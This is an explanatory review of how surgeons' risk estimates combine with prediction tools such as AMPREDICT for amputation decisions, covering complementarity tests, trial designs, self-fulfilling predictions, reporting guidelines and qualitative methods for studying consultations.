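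That meta-analysis covers experiments from before 2024, and AI systems have improved greatly since. But a more accurate tool is also harder to improve on, so progress in AI may make complementarity rarer even as predictions get better. In Agarwal and colleagues' recent experiment, radiologists gained nothing on average from AI predictions, which suggests that complementarity is still hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues mention a few studies in which people with AI beat the AI alone, so complementarity is possible but shouldn't be assumed.

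A formula weights a surgeon's estimate by how accurate similar estimates were in the past, even when she has an unusually good reason for hers. Suppose SORT gives a patient a 2% risk, and an hour before the operation a scan shows that his bowel has also lost its blood supply. The surgeon now thinks he will almost certainly die. The most she can enter is "over 50%", and the formula gives 22%, because teams who chose that range for patients like him were usually too pessimistic. Her reason is much better than theirs were, so she should ignore the formula. But surgeons who are merely pessimistic can also feel that they have a special reason. It therefore seems better to use the formula for ordinary disagreements and depart from it only when the surgeon can name a specific fact that the tool has no entry for.

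A formula makes no inferences about treatment, so it avoids the problem that Nyberg and colleagues found for clinicians who are mistaken about how earlier patients were treated. A surgeon who reads the formula's output can still have this problem.

### Testing whether the clinician adds anything

Before combining clinicians' predictions with a tool's, researchers can check whether clinicians know anything that the tool doesn't. In a framework that Alur, Raghavan and Shah proposed in 2024, researchers find patients whom the tool can't tell apart and see whether clinicians' predictions still distinguish the ones who have the outcome.

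A simple version for amputation would pair patients with the same predicted risk from the tool, one of whom died within the year. If the surgeon's estimate adds nothing, she will have rated the patient who died as higher risk in about half of the pairs, ignoring ties. Suppose she did so in 27 of 40 pairs. A surgeon with no extra information would do that well only about 2% of the time, so she probably has some.

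SNAP-2's formula amounts to a similar test. Among patients with the same SORT risk, those the teams put in higher ranges were significantly more likely to die. Some of this could be an artefact, because the formula makes poor use of SORT's figure and the teams' estimates may have compensated for that. The rise in the C-statistic from 0.900 to 0.920 is more reliable evidence, since SORT's own C-statistic doesn't depend on how the formula uses it. So the teams had information that SORT lacked. But SORT has only six predictors, and surgeons might add less to a tool such as AMPREDICT-Mortality, which includes blood tests and functional status.

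The test can't show what the extra information is. It may be frailty, which developers could measure and add to the tool, as Protopapa and colleagues suggest for a future version of SORT. The tool would then predict better and the clinician would have less to add, so complementarity might disappear.

Some of the information in a clinician's prediction may also come from the clinician's own effect on the outcome. If a surgeon expects a patient to die and therefore treats complications less actively, the surgeon's prediction will look well informed. Wong and colleagues worry about the opposite effect, in which a team that expects trouble takes more care and makes its estimate of the risk look too high. Estimates from clinicians who aren't treating the patient would avoid both problems, but those clinicians would know less about the patient.

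As Ferrario and colleagues point out, methods like this still learn from cases whose outcomes are known. They can identify the kinds of patient for whom adding a surgeon's judgement has improved predictions, but not whether her judgement about the current patient is right.

### Is complementarity the right goal?

Ferrario and colleagues defend the concept of complementarity, but they think researchers have asked too much of it. They consider four objections.

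Nobody has a proper theory of when complementarity occurs, meaning when a clinician and a tool together predict better than either alone. The usual explanation is that people and AI have different information and abilities, but this is true of almost any pair and doesn't specify how to merge two predictions. Ferrario and colleagues draw on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. They treat a clinician consulting a tool in a set way as one such process. A record of beating both the clinician alone and the tool alone is then evidence that the process is reliable, and it gives a patient who can't check the surgeon's estimate of 27% a reason to accept it. This argument explains why complementarity matters, but not when to expect it. For probabilities, the arithmetic of shared and separate information comes closer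 to explaining that.

Another objection is that complementarity is visible only in hindsight, because nobody knows at the time of the decision whether the combined estimate will turn out better than the tool's. Ferrario and colleagues reply that this is true of any track record, and that a good one is still a reason for confidence as long as the tool, the clinicians and the patients stay much the same. Their reply is sound in principle but hard to apply to amputation. PERCEIVE's hospitals enrolled about 14 patients each in seven months, and each patient must be followed for a year to learn the one-year outcome. A single hospital would need a very long time to build a useful record, and its tool and surgeons might change in the meantime.

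A clinician and a tool can also be complementary and still predict poorly. Suppose the clinician's Brier score is 0.25, the tool's is 0.24, and together they score 0.23. That counts as complementarity, but giving every patient in PERCEIVE's cohort the average risk of death within a year would have scored better, at 0.203. An overall gain can also hide a loss for one group, such as women, who are scarce in the veterans' data. Ferrario and colleagues accept these limits and want complementarity treated as one sign of reliability, alongside external validation, calibration, subgroup checks, training and monitoring. They also don't think a reliable process needs complementarity. Nobody could improve on a perfect tool, so a clinician would be right to always defer to it.

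The last objection is that a tiny gain counts as much as a large one, whatever it costs. Ferrario and colleagues therefore define a net gain:

$$\text{net gain} = (\text{better single score} - \text{combined score}) - \lambda \times \text{cost}$$

Here λ is the smallest improvement that an institution would accept for each unit of cost. In the worked example, the formula has a Brier score of 0.197 and the tool 0.202, an improvement of 0.005. If getting a careful estimate from a consultant takes ten minutes, it is worthwhile only if the hospital would accept an improvement of 0.0005 for each minute of the consultant's time. They suggest that institutions set λ through policy, by analogy with other cases or by deliberation, but a vascular department is unlikely to have a view on what λ should be.

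Counting the decisions that change would be more natural. A better estimate doesn't help a surgeon and patient who would go ahead with the amputation at either 20% or 27%, but it helps them a lot if they would switch to palliative care at 25%. Ferrario and colleagues give an example where the gain isn't worth the time, a forensic laboratory in which an examiner and a voice-recognition tool nearly always agree. Combining them makes the results slightly more accurate, but every extra check takes up the examiner's time and delays a court case. They advise regulators not to require complementarity, because developers would then aim for any measurable gain over the better of person and tool, however small or fragile.

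## How should experiments and trials measure what clinician and tool achieve together?

A vascular department may give its surgeons a prediction tool in the hope that they will estimate risk more accurately, make better decisions, or help patients live longer with less regret. Each is a different estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, and a study designed for one can miss the others.

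| What the study estimates | How researchers can measure it | What they have to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the revised estimate | Brier score and calibration | Clinician alone, tool alone, and clinician with tool, on the same patients |
| Quality of the decision | Legs removed that would have recovered, and legs kept that went on to fail | Decisions made with and without the tool, including decisions not to amputate |
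| Patient outcome | Survival, walking, time spent at home | Everyone considered for amputation, in randomised groups |
| Regret or satisfaction | A questionnaire some months later | The same randomised groups, with a plan for patients who have died |

Regret is the hardest of these to interpret, because a patient can regret a sensible decision that turned out badly. Randomisation helps, since bad luck should be about equally common in both groups. PERCEIVE could not measure regret because the researchers took all their data from records and never contacted the patients.

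### Why the tool needs its own score

Most trials compare clinicians who have a tool with clinicians who don't. Suppose the clinicians' Brier score for death within a year, where lower is better, is 0.200 without the tool and 0.175 with it. The trial would count as a success even if the tool alone scored 0.158, as AMPREDICT-Mortality did in PERCEIVE. Researchers can't claim that clinician and tool do better together than either does alone unless they have also scored the tool alone.

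This takes almost no effort for predictions, because the software can calculate the tool's figure for every patient and hide it from the clinicians who aren't supposed to see it.

Scoring the tool alone on decisions is harder, because nobody sees what would have happened to a patient under the other choice. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) worked out how much researchers can still learn. Their example is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to require cash bail when releasing arrested people. In randomly selected cases, the judge received a recommendation based on a risk score. When a judge required bail, the researchers couldn't observe how that person would have behaved if released without it.

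Researchers can adapt the method to amputation. For example, they could randomise 200 patients and count a decision as wrong if the patient keeps a leg that then fails or loses one that would have recovered.

| | Without the tool (100 patients) | With the tool (100 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the leg, and it recovered | 40 | 48 |
| Kept the leg, and it failed | 20 | 18 |
| Had an amputation | 40 | 34 |

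Randomisation makes the groups alike, so apart from chance, the same number of legs would have recovered in each if none had been amputated. The group with the tool had eight more recovered legs, so its surgeons must have amputated eight fewer legs that would have recovered. They also left two fewer failing legs in place. Surgeons with the tool therefore made ten fewer wrong decisions per 100 patients. The total number of wrong decisions in each group remains unknown, because nobody knows how many of the amputated legs would have recovered.

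The same reasoning gives only a range for how the tool would do alone. Suppose the surgeons without the tool amputated in 15 patients whose legs the tool would have spared, and agreed with it about everyone else. The tool alone would have made 15 fewer mistakes than the surgeons if all 15 legs would have recovered, and 15 more if none would have. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how to narrow this range with data from the other group. In the bail trial, the range was narrow enough to show that the risk score alone would have made more errors than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. Giving judges the recommendation did not significantly change their error rate.

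Two of the method's assumptions fit amputation badly. The first is that the tool affects the outcome only through the decision. This is reasonable for bail, as long as nobody tells the arrested person the score, but in shared decision-making the patient is meant to hear the prediction. A patient who hears a frightening prediction may stop smoking and save the leg, even if the decision stays the same. Researchers could still compare the two groups' outcomes fairly, but they could no longer work out how many wrong decisions the tool prevented.

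The method also counts an amputation as correct whenever the leg would have failed. Amputation would count as correct even for a woman who would have died within weeks either way and might have preferred palliative care. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision can depend on the outcomes of both choices, and that accounting for both requires stronger assumptions.

### Patients who never have the amputation

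PERCEIVE enrolled only people having an amputation, which is reasonable for testing predictions about life after the operation. The same restriction would be a serious mistake in a trial of whether a tool helps, because the tool may change who has the operation.

Suppose surgeons consider 100 patients for amputation in each of two groups. Without the tool, they operate on 80, of whom 24 die within a year (30%). With the tool, they spare some of the sickest patients surgery and operate on 65, of whom 13 die (20%). If 36 of all 100 patients die in each group, the tool has not reduced mortality. But a study that followed only the patients who had amputations would report that the tool cut mortality by a third.

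Researchers therefore have to enrol patients when a clinician first considers amputation, and follow all of them. They still can't check a prediction of death *after amputation* in someone who kept the leg. They can ask the surgeon for two predictions, one for each choice, and check the one that matches the treatment the patient received. But surgeons choose the treatment partly based on risk, so good predictions for patients who had the operation don't guarantee good predictions for those who didn't.

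### What each design controls, and what leaks

In the simplest design, the surgeon estimates a patient's outcome before and after seeing the tool's prediction. Each surgeon judges the same patient twice, so neither her skill nor the patient's illness can explain the change. Researchers can also calculate her weight of advice, which is how far she moved toward the prediction as a fraction of the initial gap. However, she may improve just from thinking about the patient again. To separate this effect from the tool's, the software can hide the prediction for a random half of the patients and still ask for a second estimate. Her first estimate can also anchor her second, so the results apply mainly to hospitals where surgeons will make their own estimate before seeing the prediction.

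With vignettes, hundreds of clinicians can judge the same patients, and researchers can deliberately include cases where the tool is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment on withheld predictions used vignettes from 45 real patients. Clinicians always judged the unaided cases first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference between aided and unaided decisions. Mixing the order would have removed this problem, but clinicians who have just used a tool may judge the next unaided case differently.

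Recruiting more clinicians doesn't make up for having too few patient cases. Even in a study with 259 clinicians, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy without the tool ran from 47 to 75%, probably because some cases were much harder than others.

For amputation, researchers could write vignettes about patients from a cohort whose outcomes they already know, then score the predictions of the clinicians, the tool and the two together. But a vignette contains little beyond what someone entered in the record, so it leaves out most of what a surgeon learns by seeing the patient. A vignette study that found no complementarity would therefore not rule it out on a ward.

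In a trial that randomises patients, the software shows the tool's prediction for half of each surgeon's patients. Both groups then have the same surgeons, hospitals and seasons, and the trial needs relatively few patients. But surgeons can apply what they learn from the tool to patients in the other group. If a surgeon learns from the predictions that she is too pessimistic, she will probably lower her risk estimates for those patients too. The difference between the groups then shrinks because the tool has improved her judgement for both.

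Randomising surgeons prevents this. The Utrecht researchers randomised anaesthetists in their first study of nausea, but the design suits amputation less well. One patient may have a surgeon with the tool and an anaesthetist without it, and colleagues discuss patients at the same meetings. A department also has few surgeons, so the one who takes the sickest patients can unbalance the groups.

Randomising whole hospitals contains most of these leaks. The price is size, because patients in one hospital tend to resemble each other, and each extra patient adds less information. The number of patients needed rises by a factor of

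$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between hospitals. With 22 patients per hospital and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 1.42.

In a staged roll-out, or stepped-wedge trial, hospitals start using the tool on randomly chosen dates, as the Pennsylvania cancer clinics did with their lists and reminders. Hospitals like this design because they all get the tool eventually, but any other change over time can look like an effect of the tool unless statisticians adjust for it well. For example, if hospitals had introduced a tool as the pandemic faded, researchers might have credited it with the fall in deaths from COVID-19.

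### The first patient and the hundredth

A surgeon's response to a tool changes as she uses it. She may learn when to trust it, get tired of it, or stop thinking for herself. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026 that compared decisions with and without an algorithm. In every trial, some people used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 of the trials (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with use. Three quarters took place in a laboratory or used vignettes. (An AI program did the searching and screening, and one researcher checked the data it extracted, so the counts may be slightly off.)

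They recommend that researchers estimate four effects instead of one. In this invented example, each group of surgeons is deciding about its hundredth patient.

| Surgeons | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 60% |
| See the tool for the first time with this patient | 66% |
| Have had the tool since their first patient | 72% |
| Had the tool for 99 patients, then lost it | 55% |

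The *global* effect, here 12 points, compares surgeons who have always had the tool with surgeons who never had it. It is the sum of an *immediate* effect of 6 points (66 − 60) and a *habituation* effect of 6 points (72 − 66). The *skilling* effect, here −5 points, compares surgeons who have lost the tool with surgeons who never had it, so using the tool has made surgeons worse at deciding without it.

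The remedy depends on the combination of results. If a tool does harm at first but helps later, surgeons should practise on old cases before using it on patients. If it helps at first but the benefit fades, surgeons may have started to follow it blindly or to ignore it. Those two problems need opposite solutions, and researchers can't distinguish them from the four numbers alone, so Wang and Baiocchi also suggest interviews.

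To estimate all four effects, they propose a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some clinicians always have the tool, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at staggered points. If each surgeon makes decisions for ten patients, there are 20 possible schedules, so the trial needs at least 20 surgeons and realistically many more.

They also show how a trial that randomises patients can underestimate a tool's benefit. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time. Seeing its prediction makes a surgeon 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it, and long use adds another 20 points, whether or not the tool is right about that patient. In their model, each 10 points of extra agreement adds 6 points of accuracy, so accuracy would rise by 18 points if the tool were always on. If the tool appears for a random half of her patients, the effect of long use is halved, and the trial finds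 a gain of only 12 points.

The surgeon in this example is developing automation bias. Her average accuracy still rises because the tool is usually right, but patients do worse when it is wrong. If surgeons instead grew tired of the tool's mistakes, the same design would overestimate the benefit.

The double wedge avoids this bias but is much less precise. In the simulations where automation bias grew, it estimated the global effect more accurately overall only with at least about 175 decision-makers when habituation was strong, and about 3,700 when habituation was weak. Few amputation trials could recruit that many surgeons. A surgeon may also take years to see a hundred patients, so for amputation the effect on the first ten matters more. A realistic trial could record how many times each clinician has already seen the tool and compare early patients with later ones.

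Clinicians also start with different beliefs about a tool. Nyberg and colleagues note that trial protocols should include training to give clinicians a common starting point, but that researchers don't always carry out the training properly. They suggest that researchers might have to randomise both clinicians and patients if training can't create that common starting point.

### When a prediction makes itself true

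If a tool predicts that a patient won't walk, the team may not refer him for a prosthesis. Without one, he doesn't walk, and the prediction looks correct. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients this way and still discriminate well after a hospital adopts it.

A hypothetical hospital refers all 200 of its amputees for a prosthesis. A tool correctly gives half of them a 60% chance of walking and the other half a 30% chance. The hospital could use the tool to stop referring the 30% group, or to give that group extra physiotherapy. The walking rates after each change are invented.

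| | Walk, of 100 given 60% | Walk, of 100 given 30% | C-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 60 | 30 | 0.65 |
| Second group no longer referred | 60 | 5 | 0.81 |
| Second group given extra physiotherapy | 60 | 50 | 0.55 |

Ending the referrals leaves 25 fewer people able to walk but makes the tool look much better at ranking patients. Extra physiotherapy helps 20 more people to walk but makes the tool look almost useless. A hospital that monitored only the C-statistic, which measures how well the tool ranks patients, would therefore continue to withhold referrals and would drop the extra physiotherapy.

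A calibration check would detect the change, because only 5% of the second group now walk instead of 30%. But it would show a similar error after the physiotherapy, when 50% walk. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the simple setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after adoption can't have improved any outcomes, because either treatment stayed the same or the changes made no difference. Refitting the model to the new data, the obvious response to poor calibration, would make matters worse after the referrals had stopped. The tool would then give the second group a 5% chance of walking, which would be correct under the new policy and would seem to justify it.

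Their proofs assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and that the tool divides patients into two groups, which simplifies what real hospitals do. The proofs also don't show how often this happens, and nobody seems to have measured it for amputation. It may already have affected the data used to develop the tools. If clinicians seldom referred frail patients for a prosthesis in the past, those data would show that frail patients seldom walk.

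Researchers can detect the harm by counting how many patients walk, rather than how many predictions were right. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best way to do this is a trial that randomises caregivers or groups of them, because other changes over the same period may distort a before-and-after comparison. Such a trial should also record who was referred for a prosthesis. If fewer patients are referred and fewer walk in the hospitals with the tool, the tool may be making its own predictions come true.

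### What researchers should report

DECIDE-AI is a 2022 guideline for reporting the first small studies of an AI decision support system in live care. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints its checklist, which has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. Authors have to describe the medical problem and current practice, the intended patients and users, how the system will fit into the care pathway, and what effect they expect it to have. The guideline also covers safety and human factors, meaning how people use the system.

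Larger trials have two companion guidelines from 2020, SPIRIT-AI for the protocol and CONSORT-AI for the results. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items to the standard checklist and CONSORT-AI adds 14. These include the algorithm's version, how the team handled its input data, how people interacted with it, and an analysis of its errors. For an amputation tool, this would mean reporting what the software did when a blood test was missing and whether surgeons followed its least accurate predictions.

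Several guidelines have appeared since DECIDE-AI. *Transparency, accountability, and scholarly integrity* lists TRIPOD+AI (2024) for reporting prediction models, PROBAST+AI (2025) for judging their risk of bias, and STARD-AI (2025) for diagnostic accuracy. TRIPOD+AI matters most here because it covers ordinary regression models such as AMPREDICT as well as machine learning. It also requires developers to describe the treatments their patients received, which clinicians need to know to avoid the mistaken inferences that Nyberg and colleagues simulated. For consultations, *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* proposes telling patients how AI influenced the advice and asking them directly about their preferences.

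EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* warns readers not to use reporting guidelines to judge whether a study is well designed. A team could report every item fully and still have a poor design, such as one that follows only the patients who had an amputation.

### A trial that vascular units could run

A feasible trial would randomise hospitals and record estimates before and after the tool within each one. It would test AMPREDICT-Mortality.

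1. The hospital enrols every patient for whom a clinician is considering amputation, including those who later have revascularisation, wound care or palliative care.
2. In all hospitals, the surgeon records the patient's risk of dying within a year with an amputation and without one, and a provisional recommendation.
3. The software locks those answers and calculates the tool's prediction. Hospitals in the tool group see it, with a reminder that it applies only if the patient has the amputation. The other hospitals see nothing. All surgeons then give a second estimate.
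4. The surgeon and patient talk and decide. The team records the decision, whether the surgeon mentioned a figure, and what mattered most to the patient.
5. A rehabilitation team that hasn't seen the prediction assesses every surviving amputee for a prosthesis.
6. At three months, patients complete a questionnaire about regret. At one year, assessors who don't know which group the hospital was in record who is alive, who walks and who lives at home.

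In the hospitals with the tool, researchers could score the surgeon's first estimate, the tool's prediction, and the surgeon's second estimate for the same amputees. This would directly test whether surgeon and tool together predict better than either alone. In the other hospitals, researchers could measure how much surgeons improve just by thinking again.

Mortality would be a poor main outcome. Detecting a fall from 28% to 23% would require nearly 2,400 patients even before the correction for hospitals, and there is little reason to expect a prediction to save that many lives. Regret is a more realistic choice. If the questionnaire runs from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and a difference of 5 points would matter, the trial would need about 500 answers if patients were independent, or about 710 after correcting for hospitals by the factor of 1.42. If 38 hospitals, as many as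 in PERCEIVE, each enrolled 30 patients and three quarters answered, the trial would have about 855 answers. Enrolling these patients at PERCEIVE's pace would take well over a year, though perhaps less because the trial would also include patients who keep the leg.

Some patients will die before anyone can ask them about regret, and they may include those for whom amputation was the worst choice. Relatives could answer for them, but a relative's regret is not the patient's, so researchers should report the two separately.

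The weakest point is the first step, enrolling patients for whom amputation is being considered. An amputation is easy to identify, yet Gwilym and colleagues found that PERCEIVE's hospitals had captured only 77.5% of eligible cases. "Considering amputation" is much vaguer, and the staff enrolling patients would know whether their hospital had the tool. Surgeons curious about its prediction might enrol patients whom surgeons elsewhere would never have mentioned, so the groups would differ before anyone had made a decision. Someone outside the clinical team could instead enrol patients from a fixed list, such as everyone admitted with gangrene or an ulcer caused by poor circulation. Including many patients who were never close to an amputation would dilute any effect of the tool, but the comparison would stay fair.

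## How can qualitative research show what clinicians do with a prediction?

The trial outlined above would record a surgeon's estimate before and after she sees the tool's prediction. Suppose she puts a patient's risk of dying within a year at 50%, sees the tool's 20%, and stays at 50%. Her weight of advice is zero. She may have taken the 20% for a 30-day risk, in which case the screen needs a clearer label. She may know about a cancer that the tool has no entry for, in which case nothing needs fixing. Or she may have clicked past the screen while answering the phone. The two estimates don't show which of these happened, or what she then told the patient.

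The recent *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* studied 76 people whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. For a randomly chosen half, clinicians could look up a machine-learning prediction of the risk of losing the transplant within a year. Similar shares of patients reported a conversation about what treatment would follow (39% with the tool available, 40% without). Feedback from users after the trial suggested that clinicians had used the tool little and that it fitted badly into their work. Without that feedback, readers could take the result as evidence that predictions don't prompt conversations, even though many clinicians may never have looked at one.

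Qualitative research examines people's words and actions in detail, usually through interviews, recordings or observation. It can help explain how a clinician interpreted a prediction, why she disregarded it, and how she described it to the patient.

### What PERCEIVE planned and what it has published

*PrEdiction of Risk and Communication of outcomE followIng major lower limb amputation* (Milosevic, Brookes-Howell and colleagues, 2022) sets out the plan for PERCEIVE's qualitative study. Surgeons would audio-record their consultations with 10 to 15 patients about a possible amputation. Each patient would then complete COMRADE, a questionnaire about how well the surgeon had communicated the risks and how satisfied the patient was with the decision. A researcher would use the Observer OPTION scale to score the recording for how far the surgeon had shared the decision. Interviewers would speak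 to each patient soon after the decision and again about six months later, and could ask about, for example, a consultation that the patient had rated highly but the researcher had not.

Prout and colleagues report only interviews, and those differ from the plan.

| | Early interviews | Later interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 10–15 patients | The same 10–15 patients |
| Carried out | 11 patients | 11 patients |
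| Stage | 2 had no amputation, 9 had one within the past four months | All had an amputation more than four months earlier |
| Replacement patients | 4 | 7 |
| Average length | 41 minutes | 32 minutes |

Some patients died or became too ill for an interview, others needed emergency amputations, and those in hospital were hard to reach. The researchers had planned for such losses in the protocol and looked for replacements of similar age, with the same sex and type of amputation. But 11 of the 18 patients were replacements, and only four patients gave both interviews.

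The two early interviewees without an amputation must be the two who had refused one, because everyone else had already had the operation. So the researchers apparently interviewed nobody who was waiting for an amputation. In nine of the 11 early interviews, patients were recalling a decision whose result they already knew. Patients may remember the surgeon's explanation as better than it was if their pain has gone, or as worse if they can't leave the house.

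The losses also make it hard to tell how patients' views changed. Complaints about rehabilitation came up mainly in the later interviews. This may be because patients notice the lack of support only after some months at home, or because the later group consisted mostly of different people. None of the 11 later interviewees admitted to having had unrealistic hopes, but the researchers could check this against an earlier interview for only four of them.

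The recordings might have solved some of these problems. According to the registry entry copied by Syfrah (2021), the researchers had registered analysis of the recordings as their primary outcome and the interviews as secondary outcomes. Cardiff University expected publication in April 2023. Prout and colleagues mention patients who had agreed to a recording, so some recordings probably exist, but they don't report the number of recordings or any findings from them. They promise a further paper combining the qualitative and quantitative results. By October 2026, neither that paper nor an analysis of the recordings seems to have appeared.

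PERCEIVE can therefore show what surgeons and patients remember or believe about these consultations, but not yet how a surgeon phrases a risk. Two other recent studies of amputation decisions, by Ong and colleagues and Lightstone and colleagues, also relied on interviews.

### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | What clinicians think a prediction means, and the reasons they give for using or ignoring it | What they actually did, if memory or tact changes the account |
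| Recorded consultation | The clinician's words and the patient's response | Thoughts that nobody spoke, and conversations elsewhere |
| Observation of team meetings | Whether a prediction enters the discussion before the patient hears a recommendation | Private doubts and talk in corridors |
| Thinking aloud over real cases | How a clinician interprets the number while using the tool | Behaviour under time pressure, with the patient in the room |
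| Replaying a consultation to the clinician | The clinician's explanation of a particular moment | Whether she is explaining the moment or justifying it |

Interviews are the easiest qualitative method to arrange, and researchers often hold them before anyone has used the tool. In *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, clinicians welcomed a tool that predicts death within six months in advanced cancer, and expected it to prompt earlier conversations about patients' goals. Their hospital had not yet introduced the tool, so they were describing what they hoped it would do. Researchers can also show interviewees a mock-up of the display to give them something specific to react to, as in *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, where the algorithm predicted depression after childbirth,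 though reacting to a mock-up is still different from making a decision about a patient.

Interviews are good at uncovering reasons that are not recorded elsewhere. In *Combining theory and usability testing to inform optimization and implementation*, a study of an online tool for managing depression, two participants thought that patients might lose confidence in a clinician who visibly used an algorithm. A surgeon with the same worry might close a calculator before the patient came in, and the software's log would record that she closed it but not why.

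Researchers need recordings to study behaviour in the consultation itself. The RICO study recorded NHS Health Checks, in which practitioners tell people their risk of heart disease and stroke. It covered 12 general practices and compared two calculators, QRISK2 and JBS3. *Quantitative examination of video-recorded NHS Health Checks* (Gidlow, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) measured what the practitioners covered and how much they and their patients each spoke. *A qualitative exploration of two risk calculators* (Riley, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of recordings to examine how patients responded. Practitioners spent little time on the risk, though slightly more with JBS3, and they talked much more than they listened. They also missed opportunities to discuss the risk with patients. Probably few of them would have reported this in an interview.

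The recordings could not show why, so the RICO team played excerpts back to the practitioners and asked about them, as *Cardiovascular disease risk communication in NHS Health Checks* describes. Hearing an excerpt helps a clinician remember what she was thinking, although she may also invent a good reason. Cowap, Riley and colleagues (2024) did the same with patients in *They are saying it's high, but I think it's quite low*. The patient quoted in the title disagreed with the practitioner's assessment of the risk, which a recording would not have revealed if the patient had only nodded politely.

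Researchers also have to choose between audio and video recording. *Oncologist‐patient‐caregiver decision‐making discussions in the context of advanced cancer* used audio because it is cheaper, less obtrusive and less likely to change how people behave. The RICO protocol, *A qualitative study of cardiovascular disease risk communication in NHS Health Check*, argues for video because it captures gestures and expressions. In a study of a prediction tool, video can also show whether the surgeon turned the screen towards the patient. In *Communicating treatment options to older patients with advanced kidney disease*, researchers placed small cameras or voice recorders in the room and then left, except twice, when the patient asked them to stay. Under PERCEIVE's simpler plan, surgeons were to choose the patients and make the recordings themselves, so they could have left out consultations they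 expected to go badly.

A surgeon may have settled on a recommendation before the consultation, in a team meeting or alone. The PERCEIVE researchers did not plan to observe team meetings, but palliative care researchers have done so. *Initiating Prognostic Talk During Hospice Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* uses video to study how staff raise the subject of how long a patient will live, and how colleagues respond. Video of vascular meetings could show whether anyone mentions the tool's prediction, and whether a physiotherapist who disagrees with it says so.

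Asking clinicians to think aloud is the best way to catch a misreading as it happens. The developers of AMPREDICT used this method to test their web page, and it would also suit the harder question of how surgeons revise their estimates. A surgeon who says, "Thirty-eight percent, but he's on dialysis, so more like sixty," has probably counted dialysis twice. She should think aloud about one of her own current patients rather than a vignette. The drawback is that people tend to take more care than usual when they have to explain themselves.

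### Two ways to analyse one exchange

In this invented exchange, a surgeon tells a man with gangrene, "The calculator gives you about a one in five chance of dying within the year." She pauses for two seconds and adds, "But you're a strong man." He asks, "So I'll be walking by the summer?" She replies, "Let's get the leg sorted first."

Thematic analysis looks for patterns across many transcripts, and PERCEIVE used it for its interviews. The analyst reads the transcripts closely, attaches short labels called codes to passages, groups the codes into themes, and checks the themes against the transcripts. Here the codes might be "tool's figure softened" and "question about walking put off". If the second code appeared in most consultations, it could form part of a theme about surgeons postponing talk of rehabilitation. The analyst also looks for exceptions, such as a surgeon who answers the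 question directly.

Discourse analysis examines what people do with their words. By saying "the calculator gives you", the surgeon passes on the figure without endorsing it. By pausing and saying "but", she then invites the man to discount it. With "so", he treats her remark about strength as a reason to expect to walk, although the prediction was about death. Her answer neither confirms nor corrects this, and "first" suggests that walking will come later. Nobody has said anything false, but he may well leave the room expecting to walk. Milosevic and colleagues planned a "theme-oriented" discourse analysis, which concentrates on passages about chosen subjects such as risk, and examines vocabulary, intonation and pauses.

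The kidney and hospice studies used a related method, conversation analysis, which focuses on how each speaker responds to the one before. The man's question is evidence of how he understood the surgeon, so the analyst doesn't have to guess. The kidney researchers found the passages in which clinicians presented both treatment options, transcribed them in detail, and compared how the clinicians framed the choice.

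Both kinds of analysis depend on judgement. The two-second pause may have been reluctance, or the surgeon may have been scrolling down the page. A second analyst can challenge an interpretation like this, and so can the people in the recording. In PERCEIVE, a second researcher analysed only 10% of the interviews, and participants had no chance to comment on the themes. The themes therefore rest mainly on one person's interpretation, though that doesn't make them wrong.

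### Joining the strands for each patient

Suppose researchers had collected everything about this invented consultation.

| What they recorded | The man with gangrene |
|---|---|
| Surgeon's first estimate of death within a year | 50% |
| Tool's prediction | 20% |
| Surgeon's second estimate | 35% |
| Her words to the patient | "About a one in five chance", "you're a strong man" |
| Her explanation when she heard the recording | "I didn't want to frighten him" |
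| Decision | Above-knee amputation |
| Outcome at one year | Alive, uses a wheelchair |

The surgeon's estimates show that she moved halfway to the tool's prediction, and the recording shows that she told the patient that prediction. Researchers need both to see that she told him a much lower risk than she believed, and that quoting the tool gave her a respectable way to do it. With enough patients, they could find out whether surgeons often do this, and whether patients who hear the lower number are more likely to choose surgery.

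PERCEIVE's plan for combining its two parts would not have produced such a record. Patients and relatives in one workshop, and professionals in another, would consider both sets of findings and propose ways to improve decisions. This would help spot mismatches, such as between professionals' confidence and their accuracy in predicting mobility, but not trace them to individual clinicians.

Linking individual patients between the qualitative study and the cohort would have been difficult anyway, because the two could have shared patients for only about four months. The Health Research Authority's *PERCEIVE study* dates the ethics committee's opinion on the qualitative study to January 2021, and the cohort stopped enrolling that May. The abstract of *Short term risk prediction after major lower limb amputation* describes clinicians' predictions and tools' probabilities for the same cohort,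 so researchers already had half of the table above, but they lacked consent to contact those patients.

Outside amputation research, it is feasible to link different kinds of data about the same patient. In *Is There a Relationship between Shared Decision Making and Breast Cancer Patients' Trust in Their Medical Oncologists?*, researchers had a recorded consultation, a telephone interview and a questionnaire for each of 287 patients, and analysed a random sample of 101. They took details of the disease from medical charts and listened to the recordings to check whether the oncologist had used an online survival calculator. A study of amputation would also need the clinician's private estimates and the patient's outcome.

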